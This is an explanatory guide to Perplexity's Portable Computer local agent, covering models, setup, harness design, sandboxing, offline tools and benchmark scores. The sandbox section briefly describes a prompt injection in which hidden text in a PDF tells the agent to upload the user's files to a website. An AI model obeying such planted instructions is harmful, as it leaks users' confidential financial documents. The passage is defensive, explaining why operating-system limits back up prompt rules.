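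A much smaller model has the same name. NVIDIA (2026) built Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB on Google's Gemma 4 E4B and released it on 23 October. It needs only about 4 GB of memory, has a 64,000-token context window and is meant for voice assistants, game characters and household devices.

Nvidia said in a December post that Portable Computer supports "Nemotron 3.5 Bolt" on the DGX Spark, but did not specify which size. It is almost certainly the larger model. Nvidia describes the model's job as "local agent orchestration", which means planning multistep work, and the small Bolt is poorly suited to that. In Nvidia's own results on a benchmark of multi-turn customer-service tasks, the small Bolt scored 55.1, while an older Qwen model of similar size scored 75.1.

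The same post mentions Bolt only for the DGX Spark, although the larger version was designed to fit on 24 GB cards. Owners of RTX cards may want to check that the app lists Bolt before planning to use it. Nvidia also does not say whether Perplexity has tuned Bolt for its harness, as Perplexity had planned to do with Lightning.

### The 35B Qwen model

Quijano lists a third launch model, Qwen 3.6 35B, and writes that Perplexity post-trained both Qwen models. This is probably a mistake. Nuñez and *Perplexity launches a local AI agent with zero token costs* (Gangwar, 2026) name only Qwen 3.8 27B and PPLX 27B as the models users could set up at launch. Nvidia's launch-day post mentions a post-trained 27B model but no 35B one.

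Quijano attended the briefing and may have heard about a model that Perplexity was testing or planned to add. The report's advice on the 35B model is also quite specific: owners of 24 GB cards should start with the 27B model because the larger one would leave less working space. Still, it would be risky to choose hardware on the assumption that Portable Computer offers the 35B model.

If the model appears in the app, it would be a faster alternative to the 27B models. *Local agentic workflows are getting crazy good*, a blogger's account of using the Qwen 3.6 models, identifies it as a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters. Its 35 billion parameters would take at least 17.5 GB at 4 bits each. It belongs to an older generation than Qwen 3.8, so users would give up some of the newer model's improvements for speed.

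### Bringing another model

Many local agents can work with any model the user chooses. The user starts an inference server and enters its network address in the agent's settings. Hugging Face gives commands for serving Qwen this way with vLLM or SGLang. Both imitate the interface to OpenAI's cloud models, so an agent written for that interface can use either one.

It is less clear how far Portable Computer lets users run their own model. Nuñez describes the inference engine as part of the package, and the launch reports by Gangwar and Quijano list specific models but don't mention a custom server. Anyone who needs that may want to ask Perplexity before paying for a subscription. OpenClaw and Hermes Agent are alternatives, and Nvidia designed Lightning to work with both.

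A custom server's context limit and tool-call format both need checking. Willison found that LM Studio allowed only 8,192 tokens of context by default, and that Qwen used them all on reasoning. The twelve brokerage statements alone need about 24,000. The server also has to recognise the model's format for tool calls, or the agent will receive the call as ordinary text and not act on it. A quick test is to ask the agent to list the files in a folder.

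The server's address affects privacy too. One of the SGLang commands on Hugging Face uses 0.0.0.0, which makes the server listen for requests from other machines on the network as well as its own. Unsloth's command for Bolt uses 127.0.0.1, which limits the server to requests from the same machine and is safer when the agent and the model share a computer. If the server runs on a different machine, the agent sends it the contents of the user's documents over the network, so the work is no longer local.

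DaisyRose is easy to try in place of Qwen, especially for work that involves typing commands. But its 4-bit version is 23 GB and needs a Blackwell chip, which rules out the RTX 3090 and 4090. A 24 GB Blackwell card would have almost no room left for context.

The DGX Spark can hold much larger models. In August, Nvidia highlighted Laguna S 2.1, a 118-billion-parameter coding model from Poolside AI that runs on a single Spark at 4-bit precision. The number of parameters a model of that size activates per token is worth checking before downloading it, because a dense model, which activates all of them, could generate fewer than 5 tokens per second on the Spark.

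### Which model suits which user

The sizes below are for 4-bit files, except for Bolt, which Nvidia distributes at about 2 bits. Lightning's size is a minimum calculated from its parameter count. PPLX 27B's size and context window are estimates based on the assumption that Perplexity kept Qwen's design and uses a similar file format.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Size on disk | Context window (tokens) | Availability in Portable Computer |
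|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 17 GB | 262,144 | Since launch |
| PPLX 27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | About 17 GB | 262,144 | Since launch |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 30 billion | 3 billion | At least 15 GB | Up to 1 million | Promised in August; no sign of release by 8 December |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B | 74 billion | 9 billion | 23.6 GB | 128,000 | On the DGX Spark by 8 December, assuming Nvidia means this Bolt |

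PPLX 27B suits people who want to use Portable Computer for office work without adjusting the model. The stock Qwen is better for people who also use the model in other programs, or whose employer requires a model that others can download and test. It is also worth switching to if PPLX 27B keeps failing at a particular task, since the extra training may have made it worse at some tasks.

Bolt is worth trying on a DGX Spark if the 27B models are too slow, particularly for long documents. It is riskier for work where a wrong figure could cause serious problems, until the user has tested it on similar documents. Lightning suits developers who want a fast model for routine steps in another agent and have a larger model for planning.

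## Installing it and following a task through the local software

Portable Computer needs a paid Perplexity plan, a supported machine, one app and one model download. Once these are in place, the whole agent can run on the user's machine, including the model and the list of pending steps. Perplexity designed the harness to account for the launch model's trouble with long conversations.

### Setting it up

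Pro is the cheapest plan that includes the agent. Nuñez also lists Max, Enterprise Pro and Enterprise Max. Max costs $200 a month, according to Quijano, which is ten times the price of Pro. Local work uses no credits, so Max isn't worth buying for that alone. Tom's Hardware mentions only Pro and Max for the Windows version, so companies on an Enterprise plan should check that their plan covers it before they buy Windows PCs for the agent.

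An article from the AI news site MarkTechPost, reposted by gmagazine, lists the requirements for a DGX Spark as the GB10 chip, 128 GB of memory and at least 1 TB of storage. The 64 GB Spark falls short of the listed memory, but the list predates that version, and the same article gives Qwen's memory requirement as 32 GB.

On a Spark or an Ubuntu PC, the user adds Perplexity's software repository to apt, Ubuntu's standard installer, and then installs the app from it. This works on both because Nvidia built the Spark's operating system, DGX OS, on Ubuntu, as Canonical's *NVIDIA DGX Spark* explains. On Windows, the agent is part of the ordinary Perplexity app.

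Mac owners cannot install Portable Computer, but Perplexity launched a different feature for them on 1 September. According to *Your files stay put* (Nuñez, 2026), the feature lets the cloud agent pass the confidential parts of a task to a smaller model on an Apple silicon Mac.

Once the app is running, the user downloads a model. Tom's Hardware describes a dropdown menu in the Windows app for downloading models with one click, and NVIDIA promised one-click setup on the Spark as well. gmagazine puts the Qwen download at 17.4 GB, which takes about 23 minutes on a 100-megabit connection. It also describes the file as 3-bit, which seems too low for a file that size. At 3 bits each, 27 billion parameters take up about 10 GB, while 17.4 GB is just over 5 bits per parameter. The download may include other components or keep many parameters at higher precision. The file size is therefore a safer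 basis for planning memory than the 3-bit label.

Linux users can choose between Qwen and PPLX 27B, but on 22 September *Perplexity Portable Computer needs 24GB VRAM* (Popular AI, 2026) reported that the Windows version listed only PPLX 27B and ran one local model at a time. A week earlier, Tom's Hardware had reported that Nvidia named Qwen 3.8 27B as an example of a model for Windows. Nvidia may have meant PPLX 27B, which is a version of Qwen.

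PPLX 27B may take longer than the stock Qwen to finish a task. According to TechSpot, it used 678,000 tokens on Perplexity's own benchmark of office work, compared with 520,000 for Qwen. How much time this 30% increase adds depends on how many of the extra tokens were output and how many were input.

Users can also connect their own model and inference server. gmagazine lists this as a supported feature, but Tom's Guide wrote at launch that users "will" be able to do it, so it may have arrived later than the other features.

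The last step is to set permissions, and it is best to grant few. Nvidia advises users of NemoClaw, its package for running agents in a sandbox, to begin with one narrow task, such as summarising a file, and to check the tool calls before allowing more. The same approach works for Portable Computer. A new user could copy a few documents into an empty folder, give the agent access to that folder only, leave Gmail and Slack unconnected, and ask a question whose answer they already know.

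### What the bundle replaces

Arm, which designs the Spark's processor cores, has a tutorial on building a similar agent by hand on the same machine. In *Build the DGX Spark AI runtime foundation*, the user first installs Docker, a program that runs other software in separate containers, and configures it so the containers can use the graphics chip. The user then creates a workspace for the agent's files and starts three services. Ollama runs the model, Qdrant stores the agent's memory in searchable form, and Open WebUI provides a chat page in the browser. The user adds the agent itself, Hermes, in the next part of the tutorial.

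Portable Computer has its own version of each of these, and adds the sandbox and the connectors. It also takes over some decisions and upkeep, which NVIDIA lists as choosing a model, finding an inference server that can run it, adjusting the quantization settings and keeping everything up to date. Updates are probably the most tedious, because a new version of one part can stop another from working. For instance, if an inference engine changes how it formats tool calls, the harness may no longer parse them. Perplexity can test the parts together before it releases them.

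The drawback is that users depend on Perplexity's timetable, as the long wait for its version of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning shows.

### One task, part by part

One of Nvidia's suggested tasks uses most of the local software. The user gives the agent two years of brokerage summaries, tax returns and 1099s, the US forms that report investment income. The agent has to find the holdings that cost the most in avoidable fees and taxes, and cite the file and page for every figure.

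Perplexity says the parts that run on the machine include the inference engine, an orchestrator, a planner, a tool router, a scheduler, a task queue and a search index. Some of the details below are inferred from how agents of this kind usually work.

The user types or dictates the request, and a separate speech model on the machine turns any dictation into text. The orchestrator passes the text to the planner, which returns a list of steps. Here the steps might be to find the relevant documents, extract the holdings and charges from each one, match the holdings across the two years, add up the costs and write the report. The planner is probably another run of the same model with different instructions, since the machine runs one local model at a time.

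The orchestrator then stores the steps in the task queue, along with a record of which ones are finished. Perplexity's queue is durable, meaning it keeps this record on disk, where it survives a crash or restart. If the power fails after the fifteenth document, the agent should be able to continue with the sixteenth. FutureTools' directory entry for the agent, *Portable Computer* (2026), also lists persistent state across sessions as a feature.

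The scheduler controls which step runs next. For example, it has to hold back the matching step until the agent has extracted the holdings from both years. It can also start whole tasks at set times. Tom's Hardware lists recurring tasks among the new features of the Windows version, so a user could have the agent review new statements on the first of each month if the PC is on.

To find the charges, the agent can use the search index, which records what the user's files contain and where. A search for "advisory fee" returns short passages and the names of the files they came from, which takes much less processing than reading every document in full. If the index also stores page numbers, the model can copy them into its citations.

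The orchestrator now assembles the context, which includes the standing instructions, the current step and the passages from the search. It sends this to the inference engine and passes any tool call in the model's reply to the tool router.

The router matches the name in the call to a program. Requests to read a PDF or run code go to the sandbox, and Slack messages go to the Slack connector. The output goes into the context for the model's next run. When a step is complete, the orchestrator marks it finished in the queue and the scheduler releases the next one. The last step saves the report to the user's folder.

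Only the inference engine relies heavily on the graphics chip. The other parts run mostly on the CPU, and they matter more as jobs get longer. Shen (2026), in *Rethinking the role of CPUs in AI*, argues that for an agent that runs continuously, receiving events, keeping context, retrieving information and staying stable for days are usually harder than any single call to the model. Shen was writing on Arm's blog, and Arm has an interest in making CPUs sound important, but the point fits this design, because a fast graphics chip does not help if the agent loses its place halfway through a folder.

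### Fitting the work into 100,000 tokens

Perplexity saw Qwen 3.8 27B struggle beyond 100,000 tokens, only 38% of its advertised context window. The model can still accept a longer conversation, but its work gets less reliable.

The tax job can quickly use up 100,000 tokens. Suppose the folder contains 24 monthly statements of 2,000 tokens each, two 1099s of 10,000 each and two tax returns of 15,000 each, for a total of 98,000 tokens. That is well inside the advertised window but leaves almost no useful room for instructions, reasoning or the report.

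According to Nuñez, Perplexity argues that most harnesses make this worse because their developers built them for frontier models, the large, expensive models at the leading edge. These models can handle very long contexts, choose among many tools and plan far ahead. Small models are weaker at all three, so Perplexity designed its harness and local model together and kept the harness small.

It starts with a short system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness includes every time it runs the model. A long one takes up space throughout the task, even when most of it is irrelevant. For example, the agent doesn't need instructions on formatting spreadsheets while it is reading a tax return. Each extra rule is also another that a small model may overlook.

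The harness has only a few core tools for a similar reason. Each tool needs a description of what it does and what inputs it accepts, and the model has to choose a tool at every step. If several tools do nearly the same thing, a small model is more likely to pick the wrong one. A few general tools can cover a lot of work. For example, a tool that runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) lets the model list, search, rename and convert files without a separate tool for each.

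More specialised instructions go into skills. The harness can unload a skill after use, so instructions for data analysis don't take up space while the agent is writing. The first skills cover online research, data science and coding, according to SiliconANGLE. If the harness doesn't load the right skill, the model works without those instructions. Naming the kind of work in the request, such as "analyse this spreadsheet", may help.

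Connectors can take up even more of the context. Many agents reach outside services through servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of offering tools to a model. Each server supplies descriptions of all its tools, and many harnesses put these in the context before any work begins. If a user links three services with 20 tools each, and each description is 200 tokens long, the descriptions take up 12,000 tokens, or 12% of the useful window, even if the task involves none of those services. On an RTX card, they would also use about 0.8 GB of memory with the context stored at 16 bits.

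Perplexity converted popular connectors, including Gmail and GitHub, from MCP servers into compact command-line tools. The model uses each tool by writing a short command, and it can load the full instructions when needed, so its context has to include little more than a note that the tool exists.

Commands can also keep the results short. Another job Nvidia suggests is sorting a GitHub project's open pull requests (proposed code changes) into those that are ready, blocked, stale or in need of review. With a suitable command, the agent could first fetch only the titles and dates, then open just the requests it can't sort from those.

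Some of the overhead may return on Windows, where the agent also accepts local MCP servers for desktop apps. Unless Perplexity shortens those servers' descriptions too, users would benefit from connecting only the ones they need.

Even with a lean harness, a long job will eventually fill the context window, so the agent also uses compaction. As the conversation approaches 100,000 tokens, the harness replaces older parts of it with a summary. This keeps the context at a length the model handles well and lets the model write faster.

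But compaction takes time. At the 12 tokens per second that HotHardware reported for a dense model on the Spark, a 2,000-token summary takes nearly three minutes to write. The engine must then process the shortened conversation again, because the results it stored earlier no longer match the text. For 20,000 tokens, that adds about ten seconds. The loss of detail is a bigger problem than the delay, because the model has to choose what to keep before it is clear what later steps will need.

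The last remedy is a set of self-verification hooks, which are checks that the harness runs automatically at certain points, such as after a tool call or before the final answer. They compensate for a small model's weaker planning by catching problems before the agent builds on them. Nuñez writes that the hooks monitor the health of a task, while SiliconANGLE describes a mechanism that verifies the accuracy of answers. Monitoring a task is much easier, because a simple program can check that the report exists or that the agent hasn't repeated the same failed command five times. Deciding whether a fee was avoidable takes judgement, and a local model that has to check its own answer may make the same mistake twice.

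In Perplexity's own tests, this harness scored higher than two open-source ones running the same model. The tests scored the harness as a whole, so they don't show which remedy helped most.

### The sandbox

The operating system enforces the sandbox's limits on files, processes and network addresses, so they hold even when the model makes a mistake.

A model can mistake text in a document for instructions from its user. A PDF in the tax folder might contain hidden instructions to upload every file to a particular website. The model may follow them and write the upload command even if its system prompt includes an instruction to ignore such text. If the sandbox does not allow connections to that address, the command fails.

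The sandbox offers less protection wherever the user has given the agent access. If the agent can write to the tax folder, it can overwrite a statement, which is a good reason to work on copies. Connectors are another weak point. gmagazine reports that the Gmail, Outlook, Slack and GitHub connectors go through the local orchestrator. Once a user has allowed the agent to post to a Slack channel, the sandbox is unlikely to catch a message that contains the wrong file.

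If the sandbox isn't working, the harness disables itself, according to Nuñez, or disables the tools, according to gmagazine. Either way, the agent can't open files or run code without protection. Many open-source harnesses are riskier because they run commands with the user's full permissions by default. Perplexity's rule is the right one for sensitive files such as tax returns, but a change to the operating system could stop the agent from working. For example, sandboxes on Linux often depend on features that an administrator can turn off.

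On Windows, Perplexity is adding Nvidia's OpenShell, an open-source program that runs agents in a sandbox under rules the user sets. Delgado (2026), in *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access*, gives the example of a developer who lets a coding agent edit and test freely in one project while the rest of the computer stays off limits. The agent doesn't have to ask permission at every step, and the user may take the remaining prompts more seriously, since people who see dozens a day tend to stop reading them.

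OpenShell is not specific to Perplexity. ServiceNow built its Arc desktop agent on it, and NVIDIA announced in June that Hermes Agent and OpenClaw would combine it with Microsoft's security features in their Windows apps. A company that uses several of these agents may therefore be able to apply similar rules to all of them.

It is unclear whether Portable Computer users already have it. Delgado wrote on 1 December that a beta version would reach the Windows app later that week. A week later, NVIDIA wrote that Perplexity "is harnessing" OpenShell to control access to files and the network, but did not say that the beta was out. Perplexity's description of an always-on sandbox dates from August, when the agent ran only on Linux. Windows users should check which sandbox their version uses before giving the agent access to confidential files.

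NVIDIA also writes that OpenShell keeps an agent's interactions with company systems "secure, auditable and compliant". The software can enforce rules and record what happened, but whether the agent's actions meet a company's obligations depends on the rules its staff write.

### When something goes wrong

The warning signs below are based on the software's design, not on users' reports, so they are best used as places to look first.

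Compaction can cause errors that are easy to miss because the agent continues working as normal. It may reread a document, cite a file without the page, or give a rounded figure instead of the exact one in the statement. It may also forget an early instruction, such as one to leave out a joint account. A good precaution is to have the agent save its findings as it works, in a spreadsheet with one row for each charge and columns for the amount, file and page. The spreadsheet stays intact on disk when the harness shortens the conversation, and the user can check that it includes all 28 documents from the tax example. For larger folders, running each year as a separate task is safer.

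A disabled tool is easier to notice if the agent reports an error. It is worse if the model cannot open the files but gives a plausible answer anyway, perhaps general advice about fees with no figures from the statements. The user can check for this by asking for something only the documents contain, such as the closing balance in March.

The pattern of failures helps identify the cause. If every tool fails, the sandbox may be unavailable, especially if the trouble began after a system update. If the agent can read one folder but not another, the sandbox is probably working and the second folder is outside its limits. If file tools work but a download fails, the sandbox may be blocking the address, or the machine may be offline. Running the agent as an administrator is a poor fix for these problems because it may give the agent more access than the task needs.

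Long jobs are harder to diagnose because a slow model can look like a stalled one. At 12 tokens per second, an answer as long as Willison's pelican drawing would take 35 minutes on a Spark, so half an hour without visible progress doesn't necessarily mean the job has stalled.

In August, Nvidia announced a resource monitor for the Spark that helps users see which chip is working. The monitor is part of the NVIDIA Sync app and shows current and past use of the processor and the graphics chip, much as Windows Task Manager does on a PC.

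| Graphics chip | Processor | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | Mostly idle | The model is reading or writing | Wait, unless the agent keeps repeating the same step |
| Idle | Busy | A tool is running, such as a PDF conversion | Wait, then check the tool's output |
| Idle | Idle | The agent needs permission, is waiting for a network service or has crashed | Look for a prompt before restarting |

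A permission prompt is a likely cause when a job makes no progress overnight. To avoid this, the user can decide beforehand whether the task may use the web or a cloud model and, if not, tell the agent to finish without them. The job will also stop if the PC goes to sleep. Nvidia designed the Spark to run around the clock, but on an ordinary PC the user may have to change the power settings.

After a crash, the durable queue should let the agent resume from the last finished step. But if the agent had posted to Slack and had not yet marked that step as finished, it may post the same message again. Before resuming a job that sends messages or changes files, the user should check what the agent has already done.

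## Finding out which tools work without a connection

Portable Computer should be able to read files, run code, take dictation and write reports offline once the app and a model are installed. Connectors, web search and the larger models in Perplexity's cloud that help with difficult steps all need the internet, even when a local model is running the task. None of the launch coverage describes anyone using the agent with the network off, so anyone planning to rely on it offline should test it first.

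### Tools by network need

The publications in the last column report that the agent has each tool. Whether a tool needs a network mostly follows from what it does. The last two rows are based on the Tom's Hardware article *Perplexity’s local AI agent comes to Windows*.

| Tool | What it needs | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and reading local files, including PDFs | Only the machine | HotHardware, Tom's Guide |
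| Shell commands and code | Only the machine, unless a command contacts another one | HotHardware, Tom's Guide |
| Data analysis | Only the machine | Nuñez, NVIDIA |
| Writing documents | Only the machine | Nuñez |
| Dictation | Only the machine and a microphone | HotHardware, NVIDIA |
| Gmail, Google Drive, Slack and GitHub connectors | The internet | HotHardware, NVIDIA |
| Outlook and OneDrive connectors | The internet | Geekzone |
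| Web search | The internet | HotHardware, Gangwar |
| Frontier models | Perplexity's cloud | HotHardware, NVIDIA |
| Scheduled tasks (Windows) | Depends on the task | Tom's Hardware |
| Local MCP servers (Windows) | Depends on the app | Tom's Hardware |

### Files, code and dictation

Offline, the file tools can read only files stored on the disk. OneDrive on Windows often lists files that it hasn't downloaded yet, and the agent can't open those. Choosing "Always keep on this device" for the folder before disconnecting makes OneDrive download them. A Google Docs file in a synced folder is only a link to the online document, so the user has to export it as a PDF or Word file while still connected. Documents on an office network drive also become unavailable when the machine leaves that network.

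Shell commands work offline unless they have to contact another machine. The agent can search a folder or rename files, but it can't install new software. Missing software is most likely to cause trouble in data analysis, where the model may write a script that uses a charting library, find that the library isn't installed and try to download it. Running a similar task once with the network on shows which libraries the agent needs, but they will be available offline later only if the sandbox keeps them between tasks.

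HotHardware adds that the agent runs shell commands under human supervision. Users should therefore expect to approve some commands even when they work offline.

Dictation uses Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 ASR (automatic speech recognition) model. In December, Nvidia wrote that DGX Spark users could dictate prompts about private code and documents "without data ever leaving the device". That claim applies to the dictation itself, but a spoken request to post on Slack still sends data to Slack.

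NVIDIA's statement is about the Spark, but HotHardware listed dictation at launch without limiting it to one machine, so it probably works on RTX cards too. The speech model needs some memory, which could be a problem on a 24 GB card that is already nearly full. A Spark needs an external microphone. It's worth reading the text before sending it, because mishearing "fifteen" as "fifty" could change the result of a financial task.

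### Connectors and web search

A connector has to reach the service it connects to. The local model can write an email offline, for instance, but Gmail can't deliver it until the machine is back online.

The list of connectors has grown since August. Google Drive, Gmail, Slack and GitHub were available on the Spark at launch, and Geekzone also lists Outlook, OneDrive and Word for the Windows release. Outlook probably works on the Spark too, since gmagazine included it in an article that gave the Spark's requirements, but OneDrive and Word are less certain.

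It is unclear whether the Word connector works offline, because it could use either the desktop program or Microsoft's online service. It is safer to assume it needs a connection until a test shows otherwise. The agent may not need the connector just to write a Word file, because ordinary code can create one on the disk.

Some tasks need a connection only at the beginning and end. In one example NVIDIA gave in September, the agent reviews a GitHub project's open pull requests, corrects documentation that no longer matches the code and opens a new pull request with the corrections. It has to be online to read the existing requests and open the new one. If the user has already copied the project to the machine with Git, the agent can correct the documentation offline.

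SiliconANGLE reports that the agent asks permission before sending data to external tools and doesn't let those tools access files on the device. Slack therefore can't browse a user's tax folder, but it receives whatever the agent puts in a message.

Web search needs an internet connection and Perplexity's servers because, according to NVIDIA, Perplexity's search engine and live web index run in the cloud. The query therefore leaves the machine even when the local model writes it.

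When the agent asks for permission to search, the wording of the query is worth checking. The query "Is 1.2% too much for my $340,000 account?" reveals the size of the user's savings. A search for typical advisory fees on accounts between $250,000 and $500,000 would find much the same information and reveal less.

It's also unclear whether these searches use credits. According to Perplexity's help page for the cloud agent, searches in Perplexity Ask, the company's ordinary search product, are unlimited and use no credits, while Computer tasks do use them. A search by the local agent could fall under either rule. Users can find out by comparing their credit balance before and after such a search.

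### Reviewing the tax folder

Nuñez reports that during the tax-form demonstration, Kupp pointed out that the counter for cloud credits was "just parked at zero". This is good evidence that the agent used no paid cloud model, but it doesn't establish that the machine was offline. The counter shows charges, not connections, so it might also stay at zero when the agent sends a Slack message.

Nothing in the task itself requires a connection once the documents are on the disk. A user could run it offline like this:

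1. Download the statements and tax forms from the broker's website and put copies in a folder. This needs a connection, but the user can do it days earlier.
2. Disconnect and ask the agent to list the files and read each one.
3. Have it record every charge in a spreadsheet, with the file and page.
4. Have it run code to add up the charges by type.
5. Ask which charges were avoidable and why.
6. Have it save the report in the same folder.

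The fifth step is the most likely to work less well without web access. The agent can spot some avoidable charges from the documents alone, such as a fee for paper statements or annual fees on two accounts that the investor could combine. Fund fees are harder to find. A fund normally deducts its annual charge from its own assets, so the charge doesn't usually appear as a separate item on a brokerage statement. The percentage is in the fund's prospectus.

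A fund's annual charge can matter more than the visible fees. An investor with $40,000 in a fund that charges 0.75% a year pays $300, compared with $20 in a similar fund that charges 0.05%. Without the prospectus, an offline agent may miss the difference or rely on a percentage from its training data, which could be years old. The user can avoid this by saving the prospectuses for their funds and a few cheaper ones before disconnecting, along with the broker's current fee schedule. The tax authority's instructions for the relevant year are useful for the same reason.

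NVIDIA says a similar review of two years of records is possible "without a document ever reaching a chatbot". The agent could still look up the funds online without uploading any document, but its searches could reveal which funds the investor owns. Saving the reference documents in advance keeps that information on the machine during the review and makes the result more reliable.

### Posting the sign-up analysis to Slack

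The file in Kupp's Slack demonstration was a CSV, a plain-text table, of data on how users moved through a startup's product. In NVIDIA's version of the task, the founder wants to know why activation has stopped growing. Activation here means a new user completes a first task in the product.

Suppose the file covers 1,000 people who installed the app. The task would go as follows:

1. The founder exports the file from the company's analytics service, which usually needs a connection.
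2. The agent opens the file and checks what each column contains.
3. The model writes code to count the people who reached each stage, and the harness runs it on the machine. The code finds that 800 created an account, 720 started a task and 310 finished one.
4. The model compares the losses. The product lost 20% of people before they created an account, 10% of the rest before they started a task and 57% of those who started one. The last stage is clearly the one to investigate.
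5. The model writes a short message with these figures.
6. The agent asks for permission, and the Slack connector posts the message.

Once the founder has the file, only the sixth step needs the internet. If the network is down, the agent can finish the analysis but can't deliver it.

The safest approach is to make these two separate tasks. The first ends when the agent saves the message as a text file. Once the machine is online again, the founder can read the message, remove anything that shouldn't be there, and either paste it into Slack or ask the agent to post it. The counts are harmless in most company channels, but a list of the 410 people who didn't finish could include their names and email addresses.

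### Scheduled tasks and local MCP servers

The timer for a scheduled task can run on the machine, so the task needs a connection only if one of its steps does. A Monday job that reads new statements and saves a summary should work offline. If it also has to email the summary, that last step will fail, possibly with nobody there to notice. Saving the summary to disk first means it isn't lost when the email fails.

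A local MCP server runs on the user's machine, so the agent can reach it without a network, but the app the server works with may still need one. For example, a server for an offline spreadsheet program could work without a connection, while one for an online calendar probably couldn't.

It is unclear whether the DGX Spark has either feature. Tom's Hardware calls them new features of the Windows version, which could mean that Perplexity introduced them there first or that only Windows has them. Geekzone's mention of "recurring work" doesn't resolve this, since that article is also about the Windows release. In August, NVIDIA recommended the Spark for agents that run around the clock, but that doesn't necessarily mean it has software for scheduling tasks.

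Scheduled tasks seem more likely to reach the Spark than local MCP servers for desktop apps, which may depend more on the operating system. The agent already had a scheduler for ordering its steps when it ran only on Linux, and starting a whole task at a set time is a fairly small addition. Spark owners can look for both features in the app's settings. They can also test scheduling by asking the agent to create a small file ten minutes later and checking whether it appears. Neither feature is a good reason to buy the machine until Perplexity confirms that it works there.

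### Sign-in and interrupted steps

The biggest uncertainty is whether the app will open offline at all. Quijano notes that even local use requires a subscription, so the app has to check for one at some point. The agent could work offline indefinitely if the app checks only during installation, but a restart without a connection could lock the user out if it checks every time it opens. Many subscription programs work offline for a limited time before they have to check again. Perplexity's app may do the same, but this isn't clear from the launch coverage.

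Pulling the cable while the app is open tests only part of the problem, because an agent that finishes its current task may still fail to start the next morning. A better test for a trip or a site with no internet is to restart the machine fully and then leave it offline for about as long as the job will last.

It is also unclear what happens when a connector step fails because there is no connection. The agent might report an error and stop, or it might queue the step and retry later. Perplexity writes that tasks on the cloud agent pause when the user runs out of credits and resume automatically when more are available. But that is a different version of the agent and a different kind of interruption, so it is weak evidence for how Portable Computer handles a lost connection.

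Automatic resumption would be convenient for file uploads, but it could send messages that are out of date. A post such as "sign-ups are down today" may be wrong by the time the machine reconnects. Until users know how their version behaves, they should cancel unsent messages before reconnecting, if the app allows it.

NVIDIA's statement that its employees use Perplexity Computer to "complete expense reports offline" is poor evidence that Portable Computer works with the network off. "Offline" could mean without a network, but it could also mean that the agent prepares the reports in the background while the employee does something else. The statement is also about Perplexity Computer, the name of the cloud agent, and most companies collect expense reports through an online system.

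### A short test with the network off

The test needs a folder with copies of three documents whose total the user already knows, and a private Slack channel with nobody else in it. Before starting, the user should sign in, download the model and complete one small task online.

People who control a Spark from a laptop through NVIDIA's Sync app would lose remote access by disconnecting the Spark from the network. It's easier to connect a monitor and keyboard for the test.

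1. **Disconnect.** Unplug the network cable and turn off Wi-Fi. Try to open an unfamiliar website in the browser to make sure the machine is really offline.
2. **Run a local task.** Ask the agent to add up the charges in the three documents and save a report with the file and page for each. A correct total shows that the model, file tools and code work offline.
3. **Try dictation.** Speak a short request and check the text. If this fails but typing works, the speech model may still need downloading.
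4. **Ask for something current.** Request today's price for a particular fund. The agent should report that it can't search. If it gives a price anyway, the user should be wary of other offline answers that depend on recent information.
5. **Try to post a message.** Ask the agent to save a sentence containing the current time to a file and then post it to the private channel. Note whether the app reports an error, shows the step as waiting or wrongly reports success.
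6. **Restart the machine.** Open the app while still offline and repeat the local task. If the app asks the user to sign in and can't continue, it isn't suitable for work that may involve an offline restart.
7. **Reconnect.** Wait ten minutes without touching the app, then check the channel. If the message has appeared, the agent resumes failed steps automatically. If it appears twice, the user should always check the channel before repeating a failed post.

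The restart test is worth repeating after a major update, because Perplexity could change how the app checks subscriptions. Passing the test shows that the tools can work without a network, but not what the app sends when it has one, such as usage statistics or crash reports. Organisations that need to know can log the machine's connections with a firewall during an ordinary local task.

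## Judging the quality of local results

Perplexity's tests suggest that Portable Computer does office work better than two open-source agents running the same model, but nobody outside the company appears to have repeated them. The tests are less useful for predicting how often the agent will get a particular job right. Users can estimate that better by trying it on a dozen jobs they have already finished by hand.

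### The Local Knowledge Work Bench

Perplexity wrote this benchmark itself, with 53 tasks in deep research, financial analysis and document creation. *Day 13｜Perplexity Portable Computer 實測 DGX Spark* (ivanusto, 2026) reports that Perplexity ran each task three times on a DGX Spark. The benchmark compared Portable Computer with two open-source harnesses, Hermes and Pi. tbreak reports that all three ran Qwen 3.8 27B, so differences in their scores should come mostly from the harness.

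| Harness and model | Score |
|---|---|
| Portable Computer, PPLX 27B | 85.4% |
| Portable Computer, Qwen 3.8 27B | 82.6% |
| Pi, Qwen 3.8 27B | 77.6% |
| Hermes, Qwen 3.8 27B | 74.0% |

If tasks were pass or fail and counted equally, each would be worth 1.9 points. Passing 43 would give 81.1% and passing 44 would give 83.0%, so a score of 82.6% would be impossible. Averaging three runs doesn't explain it either, because 159 pass-or-fail results could give 82.4% or 83.0% but nothing between. The other three scores don't fit a single run or a three-run average either. Perplexity therefore probably gives partial credit or counts some tasks more than others.

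The 82.6% score includes partial credit, so the agent may have completed a smaller share of the tasks without a mistake. A report with nine correct figures and one wrong one might score 90% and still be unusable for a tax return.

The 53 tasks are also a small sample of office work, and a different 53 would give different scores. If each task were graded pass or fail, the 95% margin of error on a score of 82.6% would be roughly 10 points either way. Partial credit usually makes the margin smaller.

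Comparing two agents on the same tasks is more precise, since a hard task tends to lower both scores. The margin then depends on how much the gap between the agents varies from task to task. If *s* is the standard deviation of that gap, the calculation is:

**95% margin = 1.96 × *s* ÷ √53**

None of the launch coverage gives scores for individual tasks, so *s* is unknown. The table uses an assumed value of 20 points, which makes the margin 5.4 points.

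| Comparison | Gap in points | Equivalent in tasks | Plausible range for the true gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPLX 27B over Qwen, both in Portable Computer | 2.8 | 1.5 | −2.6 to 8.2 |
| Portable Computer over Pi, both with Qwen | 5.0 | 2.7 | −0.4 to 10.4 |
| Portable Computer over Hermes, both with Qwen | 8.6 | 4.6 | 3.2 to 14.0 |

On this assumption, the lead over Hermes is probably real and the lead over Pi is borderline. The gap between the two local models is too small to justify choosing one over the other. Running each task three times reduces the effect of luck within a task but doesn't increase the number of tasks sampled.

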